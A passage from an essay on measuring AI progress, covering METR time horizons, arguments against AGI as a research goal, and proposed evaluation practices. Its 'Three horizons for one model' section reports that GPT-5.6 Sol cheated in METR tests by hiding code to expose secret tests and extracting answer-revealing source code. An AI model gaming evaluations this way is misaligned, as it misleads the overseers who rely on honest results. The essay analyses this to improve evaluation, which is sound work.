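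Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that tasks longer than those METR has now could include another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one.

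The history of the thermometer suggests another check, whether different instruments agree. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the logarithm of METR's horizons and found that a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation. That agreement is closer than one might expect if, as critics say, tests of AI measure different things. But it is partly automatic, because newer models do better on almost every test, and any two measures that rise over time will seem to match. Both measures also depend heavily on computer tasks with checkable answers. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tested more varied work, and their results were very far apart.

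### Three horizons for one model

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated. On one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. On another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

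| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the choice of rule can change the figure as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

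None of these scoring rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure shows how much the model achieves without cheating, but probably underestimates its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though someone worried about break-ins might care more about the cheating than about the tasks. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

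METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, while the model's time horizon contributed little.

Even without cheating, the measure was reaching its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, treat that model as the chart's final point. In principle a time horizon can grow forever, but measuring longer ones means writing longer tasks and paying people to do them. Timing four professionals on a month-long task would take four months of skilled work, and METR would need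 many such tasks.

### Should the field give up AGI as a goal?

Better measurements won't help much if researchers are pursuing the wrong goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should replace AGI with many specific goals and give more people a say in choosing them. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including the illusion that everybody means the same thing by the term and the habit of presenting political or ethical choices as purely technical.

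Their best argument is that promising a system that can do anything lets developers put off saying what it is for, who should benefit and how anyone would check that it works. They call this generality debt. A hospital can test X-ray-reading software on X-rays, but a "universal" system has no normal operating conditions to test it under.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that AGI is a good goal that only needs a better definition. They admit they can't rule this out and credit Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI with separating some of the disagreements. But they argue that people attach so many hopes and fears to the term that even a careful definition would add to the hype. If researchers insist on one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better reason to build something than "generality" is, but it is an even less well-defined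 target than AGI, because people disagree about what benefits them and no test would show that the goal had been met.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, propose keeping a single goal but changing it. They say a useful goal has to be possible, consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these conditions. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, for example, is impossible to achieve with finite resources, while definitions based on human abilities aren't consistent, because people aren't really general. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, loses easily to an ordinary computer program.

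Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. This avoids the main weakness of a list of skills, which can never include every task.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the argument about human limits rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but hardly anyone who wants to build AGI means a system that can solve every possible problem. If the complaint is only that human abilities shouldn't be called "general", renaming the goal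 would resolve it.

The new goal, adaptable intelligence, is also harder to measure than it first appears. Like Chollet's definition, it requires evaluators to choose the tasks and allow for what each system already knew. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, and mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. They reject OpenAI's Charter definition because evaluators would have to keep adding tasks, but evaluators of adaptable intelligence would have to do the same, since nobody can finish listing "any task humans can do".

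The best reason to keep measuring progress towards AGI is that breadth matters in itself. Even if each of a hundred specific goals had an excellent test, we still wouldn't know whether one system could meet them all, or combine its skills in a job that nobody had planned for. A government preparing for changes in employment needs to know this, whether or not researchers call it AGI. Companies will also keep making claims about AGI even if academics stop using the term, and a shared measure would help outsiders judge those claims.

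These positions conflict less than they seem to, because choosing what to build is different from tracking what exists. A research group can aim for a better cancer test and never mention AGI, while an independent institute measures how broad the leading systems have become. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, want early warning of sudden changes. The case for dropping AGI as a research goal is fairly strong, but it doesn't justify giving up on measuring generality.

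### Practices that would help

Anyone who claims that a system is AGI should define the term. Jensen Huang's announcement included no definition, so critics had to guess what he meant before they could disagree. Benchmarks should also come with a definition of what they measure, but more than a fifth of those in Bean and colleagues' review had none.

Evaluators should also fix their criteria and harness before they see any results. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon both depended on choices that people argued about after they knew whom each choice favoured. Evaluators could write down in advance which tools the model gets, how much it may spend and how cheating counts. They could still report other versions of the result, as ARC Prize does, but everyone would know which was the main one.

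A single overall score should come with a breakdown by ability. Epoch's index gives similar scores to a model that is strong at programming but weak with images and a model with the opposite strengths, and a buyer may need to know what each is good at. The breakdown should include uncertainty estimates, which five out of six benchmark papers in the review left out.

Old tests are worth running even after better ones exist. The Epoch index can link an early model to a recent one only if enough models in between have been run on overlapping tests. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it measured Claude Opus 4.5 again and got 320 minutes instead of 289. Without that second measurement, a reader might have mistaken the change of test for progress. But more results from a faulty benchmark only add to the confusion, so its designers should correct it and retest some older models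 on the corrected version. Bean and colleagues also recommend keeping some questions secret, so that they can't end up in the training data of later models.

The company that builds a model shouldn't have the final word on how it performed. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on private information. An evaluator needs access to the model and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. Companies can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets, and a third party could decide what counts as one.

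Finally, anyone who sets a threshold should state what happens when a system reaches it and what happens if nobody can tell whether it has. Suppose a company had promised extra security for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The company could choose whichever rule suited it unless it had named one in advance. It could also have promised to add the security if any reasonable estimate was above the threshold, the same cautious approach Anthropic takes to its threshold for automated research.
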